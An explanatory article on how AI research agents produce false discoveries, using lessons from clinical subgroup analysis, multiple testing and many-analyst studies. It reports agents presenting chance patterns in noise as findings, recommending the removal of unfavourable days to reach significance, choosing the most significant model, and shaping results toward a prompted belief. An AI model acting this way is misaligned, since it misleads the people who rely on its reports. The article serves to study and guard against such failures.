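# False discoveries by AI research assistants, and what clinical subgroup analysis teaches about checking them

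## What an AI research assistant does with a dataset, and how noise becomes a finding

A research agent is an AI system that writes and runs its own analysis code, reads the output and reports findings. Companies and scientists use such agents on surveys, medical data, genetic databases and the results of product tests. An agent can do in minutes what used to take a person days, so it can run hundreds or thousands of analyses on one dataset and write up the most striking results. Some of these will be false discoveries, which are patterns that come from chance, biased data or undisclosed choices in the analysis. Medical statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for decades. After a clinical trial, researchers are often tempted to split the patients by age, sex or type of illness and look for a group in which the treatment worked, and they will often find one by chance. The precautions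 statisticians developed in response are a natural starting point for anyone who commissions or has to judge an AI-run data search, though some suit such searches better than others.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes giving a dataset of random noise to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The data covered 100 simulated people, each with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural measures. He asked the agent whether there were any interesting patterns. A few minutes later it reported that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019), and that people with no formal education reported nearly two and a half times as many as people with undergraduate degrees (p = 0.007). It also drew a graph and suggested that a slight rise among postgraduates could reflect more flexible schedules at that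 stage of a career.

A p value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if there were no real effect and the test's assumptions held. Ten tosses of a fair coin will split nine to one, or more unevenly, about twice in 100 attempts, so a nine-to-one split has a p value of about 0.02, similar to that of the education result. People often misread this as a 2% chance that the finding is wrong. In Kucharski's data that chance was 100%, because he had put no effect there. The education result was a false positive, a reported effect that does not exist. Researchers commonly call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. At that threshold, about one in 20 tests will give a false positive when there is no real effect, and the risk of at least one grows with each test.

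The agent withdrew the finding only when Kucharski, who already suspected a problem, asked whether the analysis was robust given how many things the agent had compared. It then gave two sound statistical reasons. It counted about 25 tests and applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p value by the number of tests. This raised the p value from 0.019 to 0.475, far from significant. The agent also acknowledged that it had picked the two education groups for the second comparison after seeing which were furthest apart, so the p value of 0.007 was not independent evidence.

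Kucharski then ran a new session on the same data and got an entirely different set of findings. The agent reported that women averaged 12.4 leisure activities a month against 5.8 for men (p = 0.0001) and spent more hours on the internet (p = 0.04). Two other results were subgroup claims, which are claims that an effect differs between parts of the sample that share some characteristic, such as age. The agent reported that more screen time was associated with fewer daily steps among people aged 18 to 30 but with more among the over-70s. It also reported that more screen time was associated with more walking among professionals but less among unemployed people. The agent offered an explanation for each result, for instance that screen use in old age may be a sign of general engagement. Such explanations make it harder to judge how credible a claim is.

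The agent gave no p value for either subgroup claim. If the four age groups were similar in size, with about 25 people each, the correlations it reported for the youngest and oldest groups (−0.26 and +0.17) would have p values of roughly 0.2 and 0.4. Neither would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, even before correcting for multiple tests.

The difference between women and men is harder to explain. Applying the Bonferroni correction for 25 tests raises its p value from 0.0001 to 25 × 0.0001 = 0.0025, which is still highly significant. The corrected value would reach 0.05 only with 500 tests. Kucharski does not explain the result. It could be due to chance, but if the tests worked properly, running 25 of them on pure noise would produce a p value that small in only about one dataset in 400.

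It is also odd that the first session presented the education result as the strongest after reporting that it had run all pairwise correlations and group comparisons. Those would include a comparison of women's and men's leisure activities, which should have given a much stronger result. Perhaps the first session never ran that comparison, or ran a different kind of test. For example, a few people with very high activity counts can make a test on averages disagree sharply with a test on ranks. One of the sessions may also have made an error. Nobody can tell without the code and full output of both sessions. Whatever the explanation, correcting for a declared number of tests is not enough, because the correction assumes that each p value is valid and that the count is complete, and the person reading the report can't check either assumption.

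Two sessions with one product cannot show how often this happens, but similar behaviour has been reported elsewhere. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes runs on datasets in which the explanatory variables accounted for only 1% of the variation in the outcome. For example, one agent tried several models and chose the one with the most statistically significant result, and another treated high p values as strong evidence, when they indicate weak evidence.

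### The working loop

A research agent starts from a request, sometimes one as loose as Kucharski's, and proposes something to examine, such as a link between education and leisure. It writes code to load the data, select the relevant people and define the variables, and then it runs a test. Depending on the output, it may drop the idea, try another model, leave out some observations or split the sample by age. After some number of rounds, it stops and writes a report, usually with graphs. In Kucharski's first session, the agent chose to compare the two extreme education groups while revising its analysis, because of the output it had just seen.

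Errors can enter an analysis before any test is run. The computational biologist Laura Luebbert and her colleagues asked agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. One Ebola query should have returned 266 sequences, but an older Claude model returned 106, 15 and 5 on its first three runs of the same prompt. One of the family trees the team built from these sets placed the common ancestor of the 2014 outbreak in 1922. Newer models did much better on the team's queries, and a fixed retrieval tool brought the best accuracy to 99.7%. This instability is a different problem from running too many tests, but the two can look the same to someone reading the finished report.

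Computers have long been able to run a regression in a fraction of a second. The number of analyses was limited mainly by the labour of the person who had to think of each one, write the code, interpret the output and draft the text. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that this labour kept the volume of plausible analyses low enough for peer review to cope with, at least in part. AI agents now do all of this work. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that they can generate and evaluate large numbers of plausible analyses with little effort, which makes selective reporting easier to do and harder to detect.

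*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in daily use at Meta that helps staff with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly assigned users. Staff can ask for a new outcome measure, breakdown or time window and get the answer in seconds. Some employees asked the agent to look for any seven-day period in which their result was significant. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended removing days with unfavourable readings. Meta had designed the system so that fixed, deterministic code computed every reported quantity, but this did not prevent the problem, because a correctly computed p value is still misleading when the week is badly chosen.

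### A search by 950 agents

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) illustrates the present scale. The company announced in September that its agents, with only high-level direction from its scientists, had found an undescribed enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. A run of repeating DNA beside the enzyme's gene resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The accompanying preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, covers a survey of a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters.

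*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search as the preprint reports it. Anthropic's team supplied a single research brief. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input. The "950 agents" in press coverage were 949 separate runs of the same model. The agents collected roughly 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partners, and sent 19 reports to people for review. The reported system came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading raw DNA noticed a repeat pattern and followed it up.

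This was a different kind of search from Kucharski's, and there is no sign that the repeats are a statistical accident. Anyone can count them in the sequence, and Anthropic's scientists found in laboratory tests that the cell produces a set of distinct short RNAs from the array. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and they do not know what the system does.

The dispute that followed was about whether the finding was new and important. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen said that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Anthropic denies having learned of the pattern from those conversations. It also cites a biologist's widely shared objection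 that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does.

The agents produced 19 reports from 3,564 candidates, about one report for every 190 candidates. They ranked DNA features and did not run a significance test on each candidate. If they had run 3,564 tests on pure noise at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 178 candidates would have passed. Someone who receives 19 polished reports needs to know how many candidates there were and how the agents chose among them.

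### Searching, testing and the comparison with clinical trials

In that project, the agents did exploratory analysis, which searches for hypotheses. Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand. Exploration is valuable, and agents are good at it. Daley and colleagues describe a request to Meta's agent to investigate a measure that was behaving strangely. In ten minutes the agent found that the system was counting some data twice on days when experiment versions changed. Without the agent, the question would have stayed open for a day. This work didn't need a plan fixed in advance, because an engineer can check directly for double counting. By contrast, the team's rule is that a decision to launch a product should rest on the measures, success criteria and duration that experimenters set before the experiment began.

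The problem arises when a report presents an exploratory result as confirmatory. Kucharski's agent chose the two education groups because they were far apart, so the same 100 people could not serve as an independent check. If the agent had named the groups before it saw any data, the usual interpretation of p = 0.007 would have been roughly right.

Confounding, like chance, can produce false findings. It occurs when a third factor influences both of the things being compared and so creates or distorts a link between them. For example, people who spend a lot of time outdoors tend to have more vitamin D in their blood, and the exercise and company may also improve their mood. A survey could therefore show less depression among people with high vitamin D even if the vitamin had no effect on mood. Correcting for the number of tests does not address confounding, and a larger survey would show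 the same misleading link with a smaller p value.

Analysts try to reduce confounding by adjusting for other variables, but they have to decide which ones. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other to find none. Both had to use defensible methods. The first reported a small association (p = 0.0006) and the second reported none (p = 0.855). These results conflict less than they appear to, because the second agent's estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with the first's. Even so, readers who saw only one report would draw different conclusions depending on which one it was.

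Randomised clinical trials largely remove this difficulty from the main comparison. Chance decides who gets the drug, so outdoor types make up a similar share of both groups. If the researchers ran the trial properly, a difference in outcomes is either an effect of the drug or luck. Trials are therefore a good place to study what searching does to evidence, because there are fewer other explanations to consider.

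Clinical trials also create a strong and familiar temptation to search for subgroups in which a treatment works. A trial can take years and involve thousands of patients. When the overall result disappoints, the investigators still have data on characteristics such as age, sex and other illnesses, and a company with a drug to sell or a doctor with patients to treat has good reason to hope the treatment works for somebody. Trial statisticians responded with written plans, direct tests of whether effects differ between subgroups, and criteria for judging subgroup claims. Researchers have tested some claimed subgroup effects in new trials, so there is a partial record of which claims held up. Most fields that now use research agents have nothing comparable.

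The comparison with clinical trials has limits. Much of the data that agents search comes from surveys, records and databases without randomisation, so confounding remains even after every precaution against chance. The number of comparisons also differs, because a trial team typically examines a modest list of subgroups for one treatment and can write that list down before the results arrive, while an agent with a loose brief chooses the outcome, the supposed cause and the subgroups as it goes along.

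## Counting every comparison the system could have made

When a system runs m tests on pure noise with a significance threshold of α, each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, they all avoid a false positive with probability (1 − α)^m. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − (1 − α)^m. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate.

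With a threshold of 0.05, the family-wise error rate is 40% for 10 tests and 99.4% for 100. For the roughly 25 tests that Kucharski's agent counted, it is 72%.

The expected number of false positives is simpler to calculate. Each test contributes α on average, so m tests with no real effects contribute αm, which is 1.25 for 25 tests. This holds for correlated tests too, because averages add up even when the tests are related. Suppose an agent unknowingly runs the same test 25 times under different variable names. It gets no false positives in 95% of datasets and 25 in the other 5%. The average is still 1.25, although the family-wise error rate is only 5%. Most real searches fall between this case and full independence, so their false positives tend to occur in clusters, which a reader can easily mistake for several findings that support one another.

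The number of tests grows quickly when an analysis includes subgroups. Suppose an agent has data from a drug trial with 12 yes/no traits for each patient, such as whether the patient smokes. Each trait defines two subgroups, for a total of 24. The 66 possible pairs of traits each define four more, such as smokers with diabetes, adding 264. If the agent tests the drug's effect on 20 outcomes in each of these 288 subgroups, it runs 5,760 tests. If the drug does nothing, about 288 of those tests will be significant at the 0.05 level. Allowing combinations of three traits would add 1,760 subgroups and bring the totals to about 41,000 tests and 2,050 false positives.

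A search this large can also produce very small p values by chance. If the 5,760 tests were independent, there would be a 44% chance of at least one p value of 0.0001 or lower. Overlap between the subgroups changes that figure, but a result that would be striking in a single test is fairly ordinary here. The count m should include every test the agent ran, however few it reports, and in principle should also allow for tests it could have run but didn't.

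The family-wise error rate is a strict standard, since one false positive among hundreds of findings counts as a failure. Someone looking for leads to follow up may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false positives. If an agent reports 200 findings and about 10 are false, the false discovery rate is around 5%, even though the report almost certainly contains an error. Statisticians have procedures for controlling either rate, but testing every comparison at 0.05 doesn't control either one.

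### How many of the hypotheses were true

With a threshold of 0.05, far more than 5% of significant findings can be false. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) shows this with an example of 1,000 tests on candidate drugs. Suppose 10% of the drugs work and the tests have 80% power, meaning they detect a real effect 80% of the time. Then 80 of the 100 drugs that work give a significant result, and so do 45 (5%) of the 900 that don't. So 45 of the 125 significant findings, or 36%, are false.

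The result changes a great deal with the share of hypotheses that were true to begin with. These are the expected results of 1,000 tests at the 0.05 level:

| Hypotheses that are true | Power | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 1% | 50% | 5 | about 50 | 91% |

A late-stage trial of a drug that did well in earlier studies might resemble the top row. An agent that tries every pair of variables in a survey is probably closer to the bottom row, because few of the pairs have a real link and many of those links are weak.

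*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this reasoning famous. In its formula, R is the ratio of true to false relationships among those tested, and α is the significance threshold. The probability that a significant finding is true is power × R / (power × R + α), so the finding is more likely true than false only if power × R is greater than α. With 50% power and a threshold of 0.05, that requires more than one true relationship for every ten false ones.

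One of his examples closely resembles an automated search. A team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia. About ten have a real link, and the study has 60% power. At the 0.05 level, the team can expect six true findings and about 5,000 false ones, so a finding that barely reaches significance has roughly a one in 800 chance of being true. The search is still somewhat useful, because the chance was one in 10,000 before the study.

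Ioannidis also adds a term for bias, the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive. They might do this by dropping certain patients or adding subgroup analyses afterwards. A bias of 10% cuts the chance that the gene finding is true by almost two-thirds. In Colquhoun's example, the same bias would add about 86 more ineffective drugs to the positive findings and raise the share of those findings that are false from 36% to 61%.

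Goodman and Greenland (2007) wrote the main reply, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*. They agreed that there are more false claims than many people suppose, but argued that Ioannidis's proof was partly circular, because the only study designs whose findings came out more likely true than false were those he had given at least even odds at the start. They traced this to two assumptions. The model treated every p value below 0.05 alike, so 0.001 counted for no more than 0.049, and even the "minimal" bias term of 10% removed most of a study's value as evidence.

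Colquhoun's simulations support the point about p values. When 10% of hypotheses were true, 36% of all significant results were false, but among results with p values between 0.045 and 0.05 the figure was 76%. A very small p value from an honestly run test is much stronger evidence than the average significant result, and one just under the threshold is much weaker. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any threshold, and that his examples gave findings between a 0.1% and an 85% chance of being true.

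Ioannidis also argued that a finding is less likely to be true when many teams pursue the same question. Goodman and Greenland replied that more studies produce more false positives but not a higher proportion of them. Who is right depends on which results readers see. Suppose ten teams each test Colquhoun's 1,000 drugs in independent studies. If all the results are public, 36% of the significant ones are false, as before. If readers hear about a drug whenever at least one team gets a significant result, they will hear about all 100 effective drugs and about 360 of the 900 ineffective ones. Running an agent many times and keeping the best report creates a similar problem, though runs on one dataset are not independent.

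Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, estimated the share of findings that are false instead of assuming it. For clinical trials in leading journals, they put it at no more than about 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%). This is strong evidence against applying Ioannidis's claim that most published findings are false to such trials. It gives little reassurance about findings from a data search, because trials in leading journals usually test a small number of promising treatments.

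Schimmack and Bartoš's method is useful for data searches, however. It uses Sorić's formula for the largest share of significant findings that could be false, which doesn't require guessing how many hypotheses were true. If d is the proportion of all tests that came out significant and α is the significance threshold, the maximum is (1/d − 1) × α/(1 − α). In Colquhoun's example, 125 of 1,000 tests were significant, so d is 0.125 and the maximum is 37%, close to the true figure of 36%. Schimmack and Bartoš had to estimate d with a statistical model because journals tend to leave out negative results. Someone with a complete record of an agent's tests could count the significant ones instead, provided that the p values were valid.

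All these calculations treat a hypothesis as either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this simplification. Many real effects are small but not zero, and a search may correctly detect such an effect yet produce a badly wrong estimate of its size.

### Why the effects that survive are overestimated

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg in a subgroup so small that estimates of the effect have a standard error of 2 mmHg, which is roughly how far they typically fall from the truth. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 3.9 mmHg, to be significant at the 0.05 level, so an estimate of exactly 2 mmHg, the true effect, would not be significant. About 17% of studies would reach significance, and only because chance had exaggerated the effect. Their estimates would average 5 mmHg, two and a half times the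 true value.

*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) gives the formulas behind these figures and proves that the exaggeration gets worse as power falls and as the threshold gets stricter. Correcting for multiple tests therefore reduces the number of false positives but makes the estimated sizes of the surviving effects less trustworthy. If an analyst corrected for 25 tests by lowering the threshold to 0.002, the blood pressure estimate would have to reach 6.2 mmHg to count as significant. Fewer than 2% of studies would reach that, and their estimates would average 6.9 mmHg.

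Colquhoun found the same pattern by simulating 100,000 experiments at a time, with a true difference of 1.0 between two groups. The estimated difference in the significant results averaged 1.14 with 16 people in each group, about 1.4 with eight, and about 1.8 with four.

Low power is common even in clinical trials. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) estimates from 23,747 trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews that the median trial had 13% power to detect the treatment's true effect. At that power, a significant result exaggerates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Even well-planned trials can have low power, because researchers usually choose a sample large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit, and many treatments turn out to have a smaller one.

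Subgroups make this worse because they contain fewer people. If a trial has 80% power to detect an effect in all its patients, it has only about 29% power to detect the same effect in a quarter of them. Significant estimates from that quarter would average nearly twice the true effect. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a calculation by Gelman and Carlin for an extreme case, a study with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the effect almost tenfold and 24% of them were in the wrong direction.

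An inflated estimate can also make the follow-up study too small. In the guide's example, an early trial suggests that a treatment cuts the rate of some event by 35%, when the true reduction is 8%. A researcher who trusts the first figure might calculate that 500 patients are enough for the next trial. That trial will probably miss the real effect, and people may conclude that the treatment does nothing. Van Zwet and colleagues recommend shrinking estimates towards zero by an amount based on the record of past trials. Few other fields have such a record, so the simplest precaution is to assume that any effect found by searching is probably smaller than it appears.

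### What happened with one health survey

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) recruits about 10,000 people every two years and combines interviews with physical examinations and laboratory tests. The latest release has over 700 variables, the data are free, and ready-made software can download and analyse them. This makes it easy to pick one possible risk factor and one disease, test for a link, and write a paper.

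Suchak, Aliu and colleagues searched for papers of this kind and found 341 (*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, 2025). About four appeared each year between 2014 and 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Depression was the most frequently studied condition. Twenty-eight papers each reported a significant link between depression and some factor, such as blood cadmium, muscle mass or poor dental health, and none corrected for the others' tests. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one search and corrected them to control the false discovery rate. Thirteen remained significant. Twelve of these had original p values below 0.001, and the other, for inflammatory bowel disease, had 0.002. Of the 15 that were no longer significant, 13 had original p values between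 0.02 and 0.044. The p value for vitamin D, one of these 13, rose from 0.032 to 0.153.

The correction was probably too lenient. It counted 28 tests, one for each published result, but researchers may have tested many other factors, found nothing and published nothing. Suchak and colleagues chose this count because they saw no way to establish the real number of tests. A result that loses significance may still be true, but the evidence for it is weak once readers take the other tests into account.

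The team also found that many papers used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out available survey years. Two of those ten examined the measure's link with diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although both could have used 1999 to 2020. There may be good reasons for such choices, but researchers who tried several periods and kept the best result would also produce this pattern.

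The study shows a sharp rise in papers that follow a template, a lack of correction for multiple tests and selective use of data. It did not measure AI use, but Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers, explain much of the growth. The rise began around when capable chatbots became widely available, which is consistent with that suspicion. However, they do not attribute any individual paper to a paper mill.

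A follow-up study comes closer to testing the suspicion. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that repeated another paper's combination of risk factor and outcome. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. The team then had language models rewrite three published papers with altered figures. Each rewrite took about two hours, and none scored high enough in plagiarism software to raise a warning. This shows that people could produce such papers with AI, but Maupin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how the 411 were produced.

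Three of the repeated papers reported a link between low vitamin D and depression. Maupin and colleagues point to a more thorough analysis of NHANES in which the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and for whether people could reliably afford food. By their count, the three simpler papers had 30 citations between them and the more thorough one had two.

Researchers can search the same survey openly and count every test. *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk* (Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai, 2026) examined links between 619 exposures, such as nutrients and pollutants, and 305 bodily measurements, such as weight and cholesterol, and reported 123,774 associations. If none had been real, about 6,200 would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05. Patel and colleagues instead applied the Bonferroni correction, which lowered the threshold to about 0.0000004,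 and 5,674 associations passed. A more lenient rule, designed to keep the false discovery rate at 5%, let through 15,386.

Of the 5,674 comparisons that passed the strict threshold, 41% were also significant at the 0.05 level in more than one survey round, compared with 0.8% of those that passed neither rule. This check is useful but not independent, because the combined data came from the same rounds. The 41% also understates how many are real, because each round is much smaller than the combined data and has less power.

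Most of the surviving links were weak. Half of them explained 0.6% or less of the variation in the bodily measurement, and 932 of the significant associations changed direction when the team adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and income. For example, people with more cadmium in their blood tended to weigh more for their height before the adjustment and less after it, and both versions of an association like this can pass a strict threshold.

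### When there are millions of rows

Larger datasets reduce errors due to chance but not other errors. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), by researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon, introduces OpenHypBench, a test for research agents that consists of 15 simulated datasets, each with between one and ten million rows and 53 to 65 variables. The researchers took the variables and their distributions from real data on subjects such as health and consumer credit, and planted 351 effects. An agent receives only the data and an outcome to explain, such as whether a customer leaves. The researchers check each of the agent's claims by changing the relevant variable in the simulation and measuring the change in the outcome.

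HypAgent, the team's own system, performed best, with a precision of 0.47, meaning 47% of its distinct claims were correct. Claude Code, the agent Kucharski used, scored 0.31. AutoDiscovery, an agent designed to look for surprising results, scored 0.21. Conventional programs did far worse. One that searched for subgroups with unusual outcomes scored 0.06, and one that ranked variables by their correlation with the outcome scored 0.00. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current models might do better.

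To pass, a claim had to give the right direction and conditions for an effect and state its size to within 10% of the true value. The 53% of HypAgent's claims that failed therefore include some that described real effects inaccurately.

Chance can explain few of these failures. HypAgent accepted an effect only if it exceeded two percentage points after adjustment for other variables. If an agent compares two equal groups in a dataset of a million people, half of whom have some outcome, the standard error of the difference is 0.1 percentage points. A two-point gap is then 20 standard errors, which chance would essentially never produce, even in billions of tests. Chance remains a concern in small subgroups, because among 10,000 people the standard error is one percentage point and a two-point gap could easily occur by chance.

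Most of the errors must therefore come from confounding or from describing a real pattern wrongly. The datasets contain both confounders and decoys, which are variables that correlate with a true cause but have no effect of their own. Many of the planted effects are also complicated. One might apply only to certain customers, or only after a customer has gone a certain number of days without buying anything. An agent can correctly identify the variable but get the cut-off or the group wrong.

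HypAgent failed to recover 172 of the planted effects. In 53 cases it missed a relevant variable. In the other 119 it found one but got the form of the effect (87 cases) or its size (32) wrong. The researchers give this breakdown only for missed effects, so we can't tell from it how many of HypAgent's false claims were due to confounding. But precision fell from 0.47 to 0.16 when they removed the stage in which HypAgent works out the details of an effect and checks for confounders.

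More data did not help most systems. As the researchers increased the table from 10,000 rows to ten million, HypAgent's combined score for precision and completeness rose from 0.44 to 0.61, but most of the others stayed flat or declined. Correcting for multiple comparisons would have helped them little, because in a table of ten million rows a decoy can easily have a p value with 50 zeros after the decimal point. Multiplying that value by 5,760, the number of tests, still leaves it far below any usual threshold.

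## Finding the analysis choices that were never declared

Corrections for multiple testing start from a count of tests. But an analyst also makes choices that this count leaves out, such as which people to exclude, how to define the outcome and what to adjust for. When the results influence those choices, the chance of a false positive can be far above 5%, even if the report presents only one test and that test was computed correctly.

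Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed this in *False-Positive Psychology* by simulating experiments in which the treatment did nothing but the researcher could make a few ordinary choices. A researcher who could choose between two related outcomes, or average them, got a significant result in 9.5% of experiments instead of 5%. One who could add ten more people to each group if the first test wasn't significant got one in 7.7%. A researcher who could do both, and could also adjust for sex and drop one of three experimental conditions, got a significant result in 61% of experiments.

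Researchers can be misled by trying several analyses and reporting the best, but Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* that even an analyst who runs a single test can be misled, if different data would have led to a different test. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give the example of an agent studying how a higher minimum wage affects employment. It looks at the data, sees a larger change among teenagers than among adults, and tests only the teenagers. It would have tested the adults if their employment had changed more. The p value doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the agent was always going to test teenagers.

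They also work out a simple case. Suppose there is no real effect, so an analysis is equally likely to give any p value between 0 and 1. The agent reports the analysis with probability 1 − p, so it is more likely to report a lower p value. Among the datasets where it reports the analysis, the probability of a p value of u or lower is 2u − u². At the 0.05 threshold that is 0.0975, almost double the nominal rate. The agent ran only one test on each dataset, but its false positive rate is the same as that of an analyst who ran two independent tests and reported the one with the lower p value, 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

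Kucharski's agent chose its two education groups in a similar way. Even a complete log would not fully reveal the problem, because it lists only the tests an agent ran on this dataset, not the ones it would have run on different data.

### Many teams with the same data

These choices matter even when analysts have no stake in the answer. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). Allen and Peterson (2026) point out in *Intelligence Without Integrity* that neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the differences.

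Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found that 15 of the most informative choices, such as the outcome and the countries included, explained only 4% of the variation in those estimates. Most of the variation came from finer details than a methods section would normally list.

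### Nearly 5,000 analyses by agents

Human studies of this kind take months or years to organise. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used agents to run 4,946 analyses on three datasets. The first was the referee data. The second came from a randomised experiment, and the agents used it to test whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third combined US election surveys, and the agents used it to test whether people who watch more television news have policy positions more closely linked to their ideology.

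The team fixed the quantity to estimate for each dataset. Without this step, two analysts can seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. For the referee dataset, the quantity was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. The agents made the remaining choices, including how to clean the data, how to handle missing values, which variables to adjust for and which model to fit.

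The team used four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They gave each agent one of five personas, which are instructions about the attitude to take. One persona was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one as implausible. In the fourth, the team asked the agent to look for supporting results within conventional practice, and in the fifth they encouraged it to search much more aggressively.

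The agent's persona strongly affected how often it declared the hypothesis supported. The rates for the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking personas differed by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming experiment. Telling the agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect by comparison.

The largest gap came from the randomised experiment, where somebody still has to choose the exclusions, the adjustments and the model. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the gaps varied with the strength of the underlying effects.

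They also had an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run. It passed 3,303 runs (67%). It rejected 21% to 23% of runs for each of the first three personas, but 53% and 57% for the two that sought confirmation. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it. The auditor was one of the four models under test, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to evaluate such auditors.

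Standard checklists are also likely to miss some choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that a third of the 1,120 decisions extracted from 207 of these analyses fit none of the 21 categories that Bertran and colleagues had set up to record decisions.

One of their experiments suggests a practical check. They gave agents one human team's documented method from the referee study and let them decide whatever it left out. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices made little difference in that case. If reruns of a written method give widely different estimates, the method has left out something important.

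### When a belief is enough

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reports a much larger effect of belief. Claude Code agents analyzed four contested questions, including the one about immigration and welfare, with a fixed dataset for each. Each agent's prompt included a short paragraph stating what the agent believed, and asked for a rigorous analysis but not for any particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, could see its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models to report.

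The agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, the estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 2.0 percentage points. The difference was 2.8 points among 42 human teams whose views were known, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and survey years to remove any real link with welfare support. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points, so their analysis choices could produce disagreement even when there was no real link to find.

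The logs show that the two camps' results were nearly identical in the first round. They moved apart as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and the final choice of what to report widened the gap further. In one case, two agents saw essentially the same negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and decided to adjust for those differences.

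Reviewing the finished analyses would have exposed little of this. Three people with PhD-level statistical training rated each of 40 reported analyses, and the majority found no major error in 31 (78%). They saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99 models, and another agent had already checked the work and fixed some faults. The reviewers agreed only weakly with one another. A separate AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40, not far above the agreement expected by chance when both pass most analyses.

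Studies disagree about whether a stated belief is enough to change results. It had little effect in Bertran and colleagues' experiments. Alizadeh and colleagues used the same immigration question as *The Agentic Garden* and found no clear shift, although 20 runs of each agent per condition could easily miss a moderate one. A likely reason for the disagreement is that the agents in *The Agentic Garden* had to fit 100 models and report one, which gave a belief many more chances to influence the outcome. Fixing the quantity to estimate does not explain it, because *The Agentic Garden* still found a gap when its researchers did that too.

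### The m-value

The same researchers propose the m-value to measure how unusual a reported result is. It is the probability that an analysis drawn from a stated pool of defensible ones, run on the same data, gives a result at least as extreme. A p value instead concerns the results that new data would give under the same analysis.

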